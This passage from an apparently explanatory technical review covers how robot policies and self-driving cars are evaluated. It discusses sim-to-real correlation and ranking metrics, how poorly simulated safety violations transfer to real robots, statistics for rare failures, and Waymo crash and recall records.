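X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of simulated tests whose developers used this error to tune a two-armed robot. A search algorithm adjusted two numbers shared by all 12 arm joints: how strongly a joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists moving. The developers also penalized the 95th percentile of the errors, so that occasional large errors would count even when the average was low. After tuning, the positions of the simulated and real grippers differed by millimetres.

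Replay error in this form measures only the robot's position. A simulated gripper can follow the right path and still drop a cup that the real one would hold. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) therefore checked what happened to the objects. They replayed the commands from about 900 real trials in their simulator and noted whether each trial ended the same way.

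| Task | Trials | Same outcome | Real success | Replayed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a plush toy into a box | 300 | 79% | 44% | 48% |
| Thread a rope through a clip | 405 | 87% | 74% | 75% |
| Push a T-shaped block to a target | 192 | 91% | 42% | 33% |

*Calculated from Zhang and colleagues' counts.*

In the rope task, the simulated and real success rates differ by only one percentage point, but the simulator predicted the wrong outcome in 52 trials. It predicted success in 28 trials that actually failed and failure in 24 that actually succeeded, so the errors almost cancelled in the overall rate. The 87% agreement is also less impressive than it seems, because always predicting success would have matched 74% of the real outcomes.

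Replay uses commands fixed in advance, so it tests the physics separately from the simulated camera images, which helps in finding the source of an error. It is less useful for predicting how a policy will perform, because a policy uses each new image to adjust its commands when an object ends up in the wrong place.

### Ranking and success level

To check rankings and success rates, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on the robot. Let $x_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy $i$, $y_i$ its real success rate, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the averages over all $N$ policies. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

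$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

$r$ equals 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 when they show no linear relation. The line can have any upward slope and any height, so it does not matter to $r$ if the simulator adds 20 points to every policy's score.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures errors in ranking:

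$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\; |y_i - y_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i < x_j) \neq (y_i < y_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if simulation and reality order policies $i$ and $j$ differently, and 0 if they agree. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference between it and any policy it is misordered with, then averages these differences across policies. Misordering a good policy and a bad one therefore raises the result much more than misordering two that are almost equally good. A perfect ranking gives 0.

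The mean bias shows whether the simulated success rates are too high or too low:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)$$

Suppose a team tests four policies and gets these results.

| Policy | Simulation | Reality | Difference | Largest misordered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | +0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0 |

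The correlation is 0.96. The simulator misorders only A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.05, so the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.025. Both figures look very good, and a team that picks policy A for its simulated score gets a real success rate only five percentage points below that of the best policy. But the mean bias is 0.25. A team that relied on A's simulated success rate would expect it to fail in 10% of trials, but it would fail in 40%.

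If the bias is regular, the team can correct for it. The best-fit line for the four pairs is $y = 1.10x - 0.32$, and it predicts every real success rate in the table to within nine percentage points. It would probably be less accurate for a fifth policy, because it was fitted to these four. Fitting the line also requires some of the real trials that simulation was meant to replace.

The correlation depends on which policies the team includes, as it did in Wu and colleagues' touch experiment. Without policy D, $r$ falls to 0.88. With only A and B, it is −1, because the simulator ranks those two in the wrong order. A high $r$ is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can tell which of two good policies is better.

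MMRV has a different weakness. If all four policies failed every simulated trial, the simulator would provide no information about them, but the MMRV would be 0.225, less than half the 0.475 it would reach if the simulator fully reversed their order. Researchers therefore usually report MMRV with $r$.

### From navigation to soft objects

In 2020, Abhishek Kadian and colleagues compared indoor robot navigation in simulation and reality. They scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in a simulator called Habitat, and ran nine policies in both. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18, mainly because the simulator let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. A real robot that hits a wall usually stops. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.84 by changing the simulator's settings.

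In 2024, Xuanlin Li and colleagues extended the comparison to robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of existing real experiments, and introduced the MMRV metric to score the comparison. To make the simulated images realistic, they placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated robot and objects. Zhang and colleagues point out that this isn't enough for a camera mounted on the robot's wrist, because its view changes as the arm moves.

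Zhang and colleagues published a simulator in November 2025. It represents a plush toy or a rope as a dense network of masses and springs, with stiffness values fitted to a video of a person handling the object. It renders images with Gaussian splatting and corrects their colours to match those of the robot's cameras. The researchers trained four kinds of policy on real demonstrations, saved versions of each at several stages of training, and tested each version in 16 to 27 real trials. They repeated the comparison between simulated and real performance without the colour correction, with poorly fitted physics, and in Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator.

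| Simulator | Pack toy | Thread rope | Push block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.17) | 0.92 (0.11) |
| No colour correction | 0.81 (0.20) | 0.71 (0.34) | 0.53 (0.35) |
| Poorly fitted physics | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.83 (0.25) | 0.91 (0.10) |
| Isaac Lab | not possible | 0.24 (0.27) | 0.65 (0.20) |

*Correlation between simulated and real success rates, with MMRV in brackets, from Zhang and colleagues.*

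Different tasks depended on different parts of the simulator. Packing the toy suffered most from the wrong stiffness. Pushing the block hardly suffered from the wrong friction, so improving the block's physics would have gained almost nothing. With uncorrected colours, however, the policies misperceived the scene and pushed differently.

A low MMRV can be misleading, as Isaac Lab's rope result shows. Isaac Lab had a lower MMRV than the version without colour correction but a far worse correlation. Zhang and colleagues explain that nearly every policy failed in Isaac Lab, which modelled the rope as a chain of rigid links, so there were few differences between policies to rank wrongly.

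The full version also reproduced changes in performance during training. One policy for packing the toy performed best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. A team could have used the simulator to decide when to stop training. But the poorly performing versions also widened the range of success rates, which tends to raise $r$. The researchers later ran 200 simulated trials per version and still found correlations of about 0.9 or higher. The extra trials made the simulated success rates less uncertain, but the real ones still came from the same small number of trials.

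### Three policies, eight tasks, sixteen combinations

Sato and colleagues tested the scenes they had reconstructed from video by running three policies on each of two tasks. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, and the MMRV was zero for both tasks. But results this good are easier to get by chance with only three policies. A simulator that ranked the policies at random would get the order right one time in six on a given task, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time.

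The simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in five of the six comparisons and equal in the sixth. With 15 real trials per policy, a gap of that size is one or two trials, so each comparison is weak evidence on its own. But all five gaps are in the same direction, which suggests that the simulator underestimates real success rates.

X Square Robot also found lower success in simulation when it ran one policy, trained only on real demonstrations, on eight tasks in both settings. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 across five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket. Adding three tasks that require precision lowered the correlation to 0.74. The company's headline figure of 0.84 is for a progress score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks.

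Two of the tasks help explain the drop. The policy put a spoon into a bowl in all real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it had more difficulty in simulation than those rates suggest. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, whereas the simulated robot needed about ten attempts in one trial, and X Square Robot saw similar behaviour in nearly every episode. In the other task, the robot placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. A failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, which the policy had not been trained to handle. The simulator made grasping or placing too difficult in both tasks, but only the spoon task let the robot keep trying until it succeeded.

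The company compared tasks rather than policies, so its correlation shows that simulator results can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but not that they can identify the better of two policies.

In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for learning from videos of people on four tasks to find which works best. They trained each method twice, once with simulated robot demonstrations for the simulated test and once with real ones for the real test. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.89, and the MMRV was 0.06. No single policy ran in both settings, so this is evidence about using simulation to choose a training method, which is often the decision a research team faces.

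Combining the tasks probably raised that correlation. In simulation, the four methods succeeded in 57% to 82% of trials when they put a mug on a plate, and in 2% to 35% when they fitted a ring-shaped toy over a peg. If the peg task is also harder in reality, the combined simulated and real results will correlate well even if the simulator ranks the methods poorly within each task. Calculating a separate correlation for each task would avoid this problem, although each would use only four data points.

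The direction of the bias seems to depend on where a policy was trained. Policies trained in a simulator can exploit its errors, so their simulated success rates tend to be too high. The policies of Sato and colleagues and X Square Robot had learned from real data, so the simulator's slightly wrong images and physics were unfamiliar to them. A correlation measured with one kind of policy may therefore not hold for the other. X Square Robot measured its correlation with a policy that had seen no simulated data, but its main results rank policies trained on the company's simulated demonstrations.

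### Success rates and safety violations

A robot can complete a task but cause damage along the way, so *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores success and safety separately on its 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. One rule forbids toppling or dropping any object, and another forbids lifting a jar before it is closed. A program turns each rule into a small state machine that checks positions and contacts in the simulator at every step. Once the robot breaks a rule, the state machine stays in its violation state, but the robot continues the task, so the same run can count as both a success and a violation.

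The separate scores matter because policies trained on these tasks broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs. The policies π0 and π0.5 both succeeded in about 32% of runs, but π0 broke rules in 24% of its runs and π0.5 in 18%. Policies without this training looked safe, avoiding violations in about 80% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the robot never touched any of the objects.

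In August 2026, Peng and colleagues reported how well these scores predicted the behaviour of a real robot arm. They tested three trained policies on two tasks: taking an object out of a crowd of tableware, and opening a drawer after clearing the space in front of it. Each task had a standard scene and a changed one, where the main object had a different colour or the objects stood in different places. They ran each of the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real arm.

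| Task and scene | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, standard | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, changed | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, standard | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, changed | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 131 | 134 | 46 | 123 |

*Runs out of 90 in each row and 360 in total, added up over the three policies from Peng and colleagues' counts.*

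The simulator predicted success very well, with a correlation of 0.91 over the twelve combinations and overall success rates of 36% in simulation and 37% in reality. A team that checked only success would have had good reason to trust it. But it predicted violations poorly. The correlation was 0.09, and the robot broke rules in 34% of real runs compared with 13% of simulated ones. In the changed tableware scene, the policy π0.5 completed the task in 27 of 30 real runs and broke a rule in 14 of those 27, but it broke no rules in simulation.

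With only twelve points, the correlations are very uncertain. If the combinations were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation between 0.70 and 0.97 for success and between −0.51 and 0.63 for violations, so simulated and real violations could still be moderately correlated. The combinations are not independent, because they share three policies and two scenes, so the true uncertainty is larger. But chance cannot easily explain the gap in the changed tableware scene, which had no violations in 90 simulated runs and 53 in 90 real ones.

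Half of the twelve simulated violation rates were zero, which limits what a correlation can show. But the correlation was only 0.02 for the drawer task alone, where the simulated rates did vary. GR00T N1.6, a policy from NVIDIA, had the most simulated violations in both drawer scenes. On the real robot, it had by far the most violations in the standard scene (21) and by far the fewest in the changed scene (4).

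Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. Their evidence for the first claim is thin. It comes from the rate of runs that were both successful and safe, which had a correlation of 0.88, but a policy can score well on that measure mainly by succeeding often. When the researchers compared violations alone, the simulator ranked policies differently in six cases, and only two of those differences held on the real robot.

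Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator scored the real runs, while state machines scored the simulated ones. The two methods may differ on when a tilted cup counts as toppled. The simulated tableware also seems suspiciously stable. In the main benchmark of seven policies, the robot touched at least one object in 4,013 runs of the tableware tasks and broke no rules in any of them. Either simulated cups are harder to knock over than real ones, or the state machines miss some of the falls.

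There are also physical reasons to expect violations to transfer worse than success. Retrieving an object from a crowd depends mostly on where the gripper goes, which simulators reproduce well, but whether a neighbouring glass falls over depends on the details of contact. A glass with base radius $b$, pushed slowly at height $h$ above the table, slides when its friction coefficient with the table, $\mu$, is less than $b/h$ and tips over when $\mu > b/h$. For a glass with a base radius of 3 cm, pushed 8 cm above the table, the boundary is $\mu = 0.375$. A simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.3 would show the glass sliding harmlessly aside, while on a real table with a coefficient of 0.5 it would fall, even though the robot might retrieve its target in both cases.

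Repeated attempts add to the difference. A robot that fails to grasp an object can try again and still succeed, but each new attempt adds more contacts, and any one of them can cause a violation. Suppose a contact topples something 1% of the time in simulation and 5% of the time in reality. After ten contacts, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% in simulation and 40% in reality.

One experiment with two scenes can't establish how common this pattern is. But it shows that how well a simulator predicts success doesn't indicate how well it predicts safety violations, so a team that wants to use simulated violation rates has to compare them with real ones too.

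### Learned simulators as evaluators

All the simulators in the comparisons above calculate physics. A learned simulator, such as Zbinden and colleagues' surgical video model, instead predicts what the robot's camera would show. The simulation starts from the first image of a real trial. The policy chooses a short series of actions, the video model generates the images that should follow, and these two steps repeat. A person, or a second model that can interpret video, then judges whether the robot succeeded.

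Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, describe in detail how such a model turns actions into video. They first draw each action as a skeleton of the robot arm in the camera image, so that the model can see where the arm should go. A network compresses the recorded video into a smaller set of numbers, $x_0$. During training, a program mixes these numbers with random noise $\epsilon$:

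$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0, for the clean video, to 1, for pure noise. The video model receives the mixture, the first image and the actions, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a new video, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps.

The generated images look real, but the model has no explicit masses or forces. A judge watching the video may see a cup fall but can't measure how hard the gripper squeezed it.

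The correlations that Zbinden and colleagues reported were promising but lower than the best ones for physics simulators, and their model overestimated success. Such overestimates come mainly from the training data. Tu and colleagues note that collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they give a video model few examples of a gripper that closes too early or in the wrong place. The recordings often show a closing gripper followed by a lifted object, so the model may generate the lifted object even when the gripper has missed.

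A simple calculation shows what this does to the measures. Suppose the model turns a fraction $q$ of all failures into successes. A policy with real success rate $y$ then gets a simulated rate of

$$x = y + q\,(1-y) = q + (1-q)\,y$$

This is a rising straight line, so the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, although every success rate is too high. With $q = 0.25$, a policy that really succeeds in 80% of trials appears to succeed in 85%, and one that succeeds in 40% appears to succeed in 55%. Because the weaker policy gains more, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30, and the team needs more simulated trials to tell the two apart. A judge who mistakes some failures for successes has the same effect. The ranking can also be wrong if $q$ differs between policies, for example because one policy misses by a centimetre and the model corrects small misses more often than large ones.

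The obvious remedy is to record more failures, as Zbinden and colleagues did. In October 2026, Tu and colleagues proposed a method for teams that have few such recordings. They introduce errors into the actions from a successful demonstration by shifting the arm, rotating it or changing when the gripper closes. Because no real video shows what would have happened next, the model generates several candidate videos for the same altered actions, and each video receives two automatic scores. One measures whether the arm follows the actions, and the other whether the contacts and movements look physically plausible. Training then makes the model more likely to generate the videos that score above their group's average.

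Training a video model with a plausibility score should make it more likely to show failures, but can't ensure that failures appear as often as they do in reality. When a gripper closes a centimetre to one side of a cup, the cup may stay where it is, tip over or slide into the grip. A video of any of these outcomes can look plausible, so the score doesn't teach the model how likely each one is. The model needs recordings of real attempts to grasp cups to learn that.

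## Rare failures and the amount of real testing needed

The checks on simulators in the previous section seldom used more than 30 real trials for one policy in one scene. That is enough to show that a policy fails about half the time, but far too few to estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. Such rare failures may matter most for a surgical robot or a car.

### What a clean record proves

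Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 50 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Kim and colleagues' surgical robot completed all eight of its gallbladder procedures, and the exact bound for eight such trials is 31%.

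Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

| Failures observed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

*Approximate numbers for 95% confidence, calculated from the Poisson distribution.*

A team should plan for more trials than the first row lists. A robot that fails once in 200 trials on average has half the failure rate that a 1% target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

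The bound also covers only the conditions that the team sampled, so 50 grasps of one cup on one table don't bound the failure rate for other cups or tables. In Peng and colleagues' standard tableware scene, the 4 violations in 90 real runs put the violation rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. After small changes to the scene, the rate was 59%. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on grasping a particular part of an object. Under a severe lighting change, the best policy's success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

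### Adding simulated runs without trusting them

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but pooling them with real ones would add the simulator's bias to the result. Prediction-powered inference uses the real trials to measure and remove that bias. Statisticians developed the method to combine a few careful measurements with many machine predictions, for example in classifying galaxies.

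The team runs $n$ trials in pairs, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same situation, with outcomes $y_i$ and $x_i$. It also runs $N$ further trials in simulation only, with outcomes $\tilde x_j$. The estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde x_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In another 50 pairs of runs, each matching a simulated run with a real one, the robot succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. The correction is 0.60 − 0.82 = −0.22, so the estimated real success rate is 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58. Even if the simulator is badly biased, this estimate is unbiased as long as the pairs and the 1,000 simulated runs sample the same range of situations.

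The gain in precision is smaller than 1,000 extra runs might suggest. An estimate's standard error is its typical variation from one set of trials to another, and here it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde x)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-x)}{n}}$$

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials, which is harder than achieving the correlations between policies described in the previous section.

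| Correlation between paired outcomes | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation used | 0.069 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.089 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 58 |
| 0.57 | 0.060 | 67 |

*Calculated for the example above.*

With a correlation below about 0.4, the correction adds more noise than it removes, so the team would do better to ignore the simulator. The last row is the best possible case. The simulated robot succeeded in 41 of the 50 pairs and the real one in 30, so the outcomes must differ in at least 11 pairs, which limits the correlation to at most 0.57.

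In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on a real robot arm under the name SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp, rather than pass or fail. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions, because an average predicts a real result better than a single run.

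The researchers first tested how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimated that this saved just over 25% of the real trials. The paired scores had a correlation of 0.72. For the general policy π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%.

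When the researchers dropped the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator could separate hard positions from easy ones but could not predict which of the remaining trials would fail. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated runs, the main method stopped improving within the first 5,000 because the 60 pairs limited its precision.

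The guarantee behind these intervals assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took the simulated objects from a public library and removed types with no real counterpart, so the assumption holds only approximately.

Prediction-powered inference also works poorly for rare failures. If a robot fails once in 1,000 trials, 50 pairs will contain no real failure 95% of the time. The correction then gives no information about failures that the simulator misses.

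### Tests that can stop at any time

The usual 95% confidence interval assumes the team fixed the number of trials in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop once the results seem good enough. Each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for good performance, so the interval is wrong more than 5% of the time.

In June 2026, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combined simulation with a method that permits stopping after any trial. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a robot's success rate is $\mu_0$. After $n$ real trials, the gambler has

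$$E_n(\mu_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - \mu_0)\big)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the trial. If the claim is true, every bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore reject the claim as soon as the money reaches $20. Its confidence interval consists of all the success rates it has not rejected.

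If the claim is that the robot succeeds 90% of the time, a gambler who stakes everything on success each time reaches $20 after 29 straight successes but loses it all at the first failure. A gambler who stakes half each time needs 56 straight successes to reach $20, but a failure only halves the money. The better choice depends on the robot's actual success rate, which nobody knows at the start.

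Chen and Weng use a collection of simulators to set the size of each bet. A program gives more weight to the simulators that have better predicted the real results so far, then sizes the next bet from the weighted predictions. Accurate simulators lead to good bets from the first trial. If the simulators are inaccurate, they waste trials and widen the interval, but the 95% guarantee still holds because it applies to any betting strategy that doesn't use future results. The real trials must still be independent and come from the conditions of interest.

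The paper gives a proof and synthetic examples but does not measure the saving on a robot. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which presents an earlier version of the betting idea, includes a case that estimates how accurately a robot arm picks up and places objects, but it gives a single estimate without an interval.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Fatal crashes are so rare that no test programme for laboratory robots comes near the scale needed to measure their frequency. In 2016, the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel. Human drivers in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule for clean records gives

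$$\frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

At the human fatality rate, driving this distance would result in three deaths on average, with a 5% chance of none. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. California's April 2026 rules require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. That is 1/5,500 of the distance the fleet would have to cover.

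Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

Injuries are easier to study because they are much more common. RAND gives a 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

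### Driverless crash records

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. On its safety page, Waymo compares the number of crashes it has had on ordinary streets with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
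| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

*Through June 2026, regardless of fault. Counts calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.*

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. Even the last row, with only three Waymo crashes, is compatible with a true reduction of 85% to 99%, if the human figure is exact. The mileage nearly equals RAND's threshold, but Waymo writes that it is still too small to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

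The human figure is far from exact, however. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an independent check using crashes through 2024. Driverless cars must report contacts so minor that most people would never call the police about them, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

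Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from just two Waymo crashes.

The two studies also give different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's page gives 6.71 human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive and adds an estimate of unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes that police recorded, and the two studies cover different years. Both still find a large reduction in injury crashes there, 90% on Waymo's page and 76% in Teoh and colleagues' study, although the 76% is based on about five Waymo crashes. Waymo's safety advantage is therefore well supported, but its size depends on the comparison.

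Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. The Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injuries did, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

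Neither comparison includes freeways or applies to other companies. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, but no national rule makes companies publish it, and Waymo's competitors release little or none. Teoh and colleagues could therefore study only Waymo.

### Replaying and generating rare scenes

Since real miles accumulate slowly, companies also test software in dangerous situations. In one approach, engineers use records of a real event to rebuild the road and vehicles in simulation, then replace one driver with the software and run the scene again. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

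The 82% is the more informative result, because a car that obeys speed limits and never drives drunk will avoid starting many human crashes almost automatically. Human crashes also test software on human mistakes, and may include none of the mistakes that only software makes. When the software in a replay brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded movements of the other vehicles no longer fit, so the simulator needs a model of how their drivers would have reacted.

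Engineers can estimate the frequency of a rare failure by oversampling dangerous scenes and then weighting the results by how often those scenes occur, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one scene out of 10,000, and the car mishandles 2% of those cases. Randomly sampled scenes would produce one such failure per 500,000 on average. A test of 1,000 scenes that all contain the pedestrian would produce about 20, and multiplying the 2% failure rate by 1/10,000 gives an overall rate of two failures per million scenes. The estimate requires knowing how often pedestrians step out in real traffic, and it omits dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

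Learned simulators can also generate new scenes, but ordinary sampling mostly produces uneventful ones. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers a video model toward dangerous events by choosing the random noise it starts from. An engineer describes an event in words, such as "a collision occurs". A second model scores how well the generated video matches the description, and an algorithm adjusts the noise to raise the score. A penalty keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, since unusual noise can produce videos of impossible events.

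In tests on driving and robot manipulation, steering raised the share of serious outcomes that the video model revealed from 54% to 94%. Choosing actions that avoided the revealed failures raised one robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. The researchers also tested the method on a toy car whose steering reversed at random, where they knew exactly which crashes were possible. The method generated crashes only when they could really happen.

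On real roads, the method has the usual limits of learned simulators. It may never produce a danger that is missing from its training data, and its videos don't show how often a failure happens, so it is better suited to finding faults than to certifying a failure rate.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that its cars were involved in 13 incidents at freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. The company stopped freeway rides and recalled the software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the cars could fail to recognize a construction zone, or they could enter one because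 they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides during the summer. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the earlier fixes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

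According to the company, the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in the crash statistics even if those had included freeways. A system can have a low crash rate and still have a dangerous fault if the fault is rare or the people nearby are lucky.

Tests for this fault should also count encounters with closures rather than miles. To show that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company needs it to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake, however far it has driven on open road. Those closures must include a range of cones, signs and lighting, because these differ from one closure to another.

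Other recent recalls concerned similarly specific situations. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) described Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covered cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The software had detected the potential flood, so a test of detection alone would have missed this fault.

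### Software updates and new conditions

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's system may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's comparison with human drivers pools data from all its releases. The company argues that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it tests each release separately before use.

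Restarting the mileage count with every update would be impractical, because a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need 55 weeks to cover RAND's 275 million miles, and developers update their software much more often than that. Past updates also do not appear to have made Waymo's cars less safe on average. Teoh and colleagues found 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, and earlier studies had also found rates well below those of human drivers. But the average could stay stable even if an update introduced a fault in an uncommon situation.

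Engineers can keep part of the old evidence by running both releases on the same recorded scenes. The old release's results are still evidence about the new one where both choose the same actions, but the new release needs fresh tests where they differ. This comparison covers only situations in the recordings, and a small early difference in actions can lead the new release into a situation that the old one never encountered.

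A car's crash rate can change with driving conditions even if its software stays the same. Waymo's data come from cities with little snow. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles on clear roads and 20 per million in snow. If 1% of its driving is in snow, its overall rate is 1.19 per million. In a city where 20% of its driving is in snow, the rate would be 4.8, about four times as high. A company that records crashes and miles separately for each condition can calculate this change in advance, but it first needs enough miles in snow to measure the crash rate there.

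## How feedback from consequences limits the trust AI can earn

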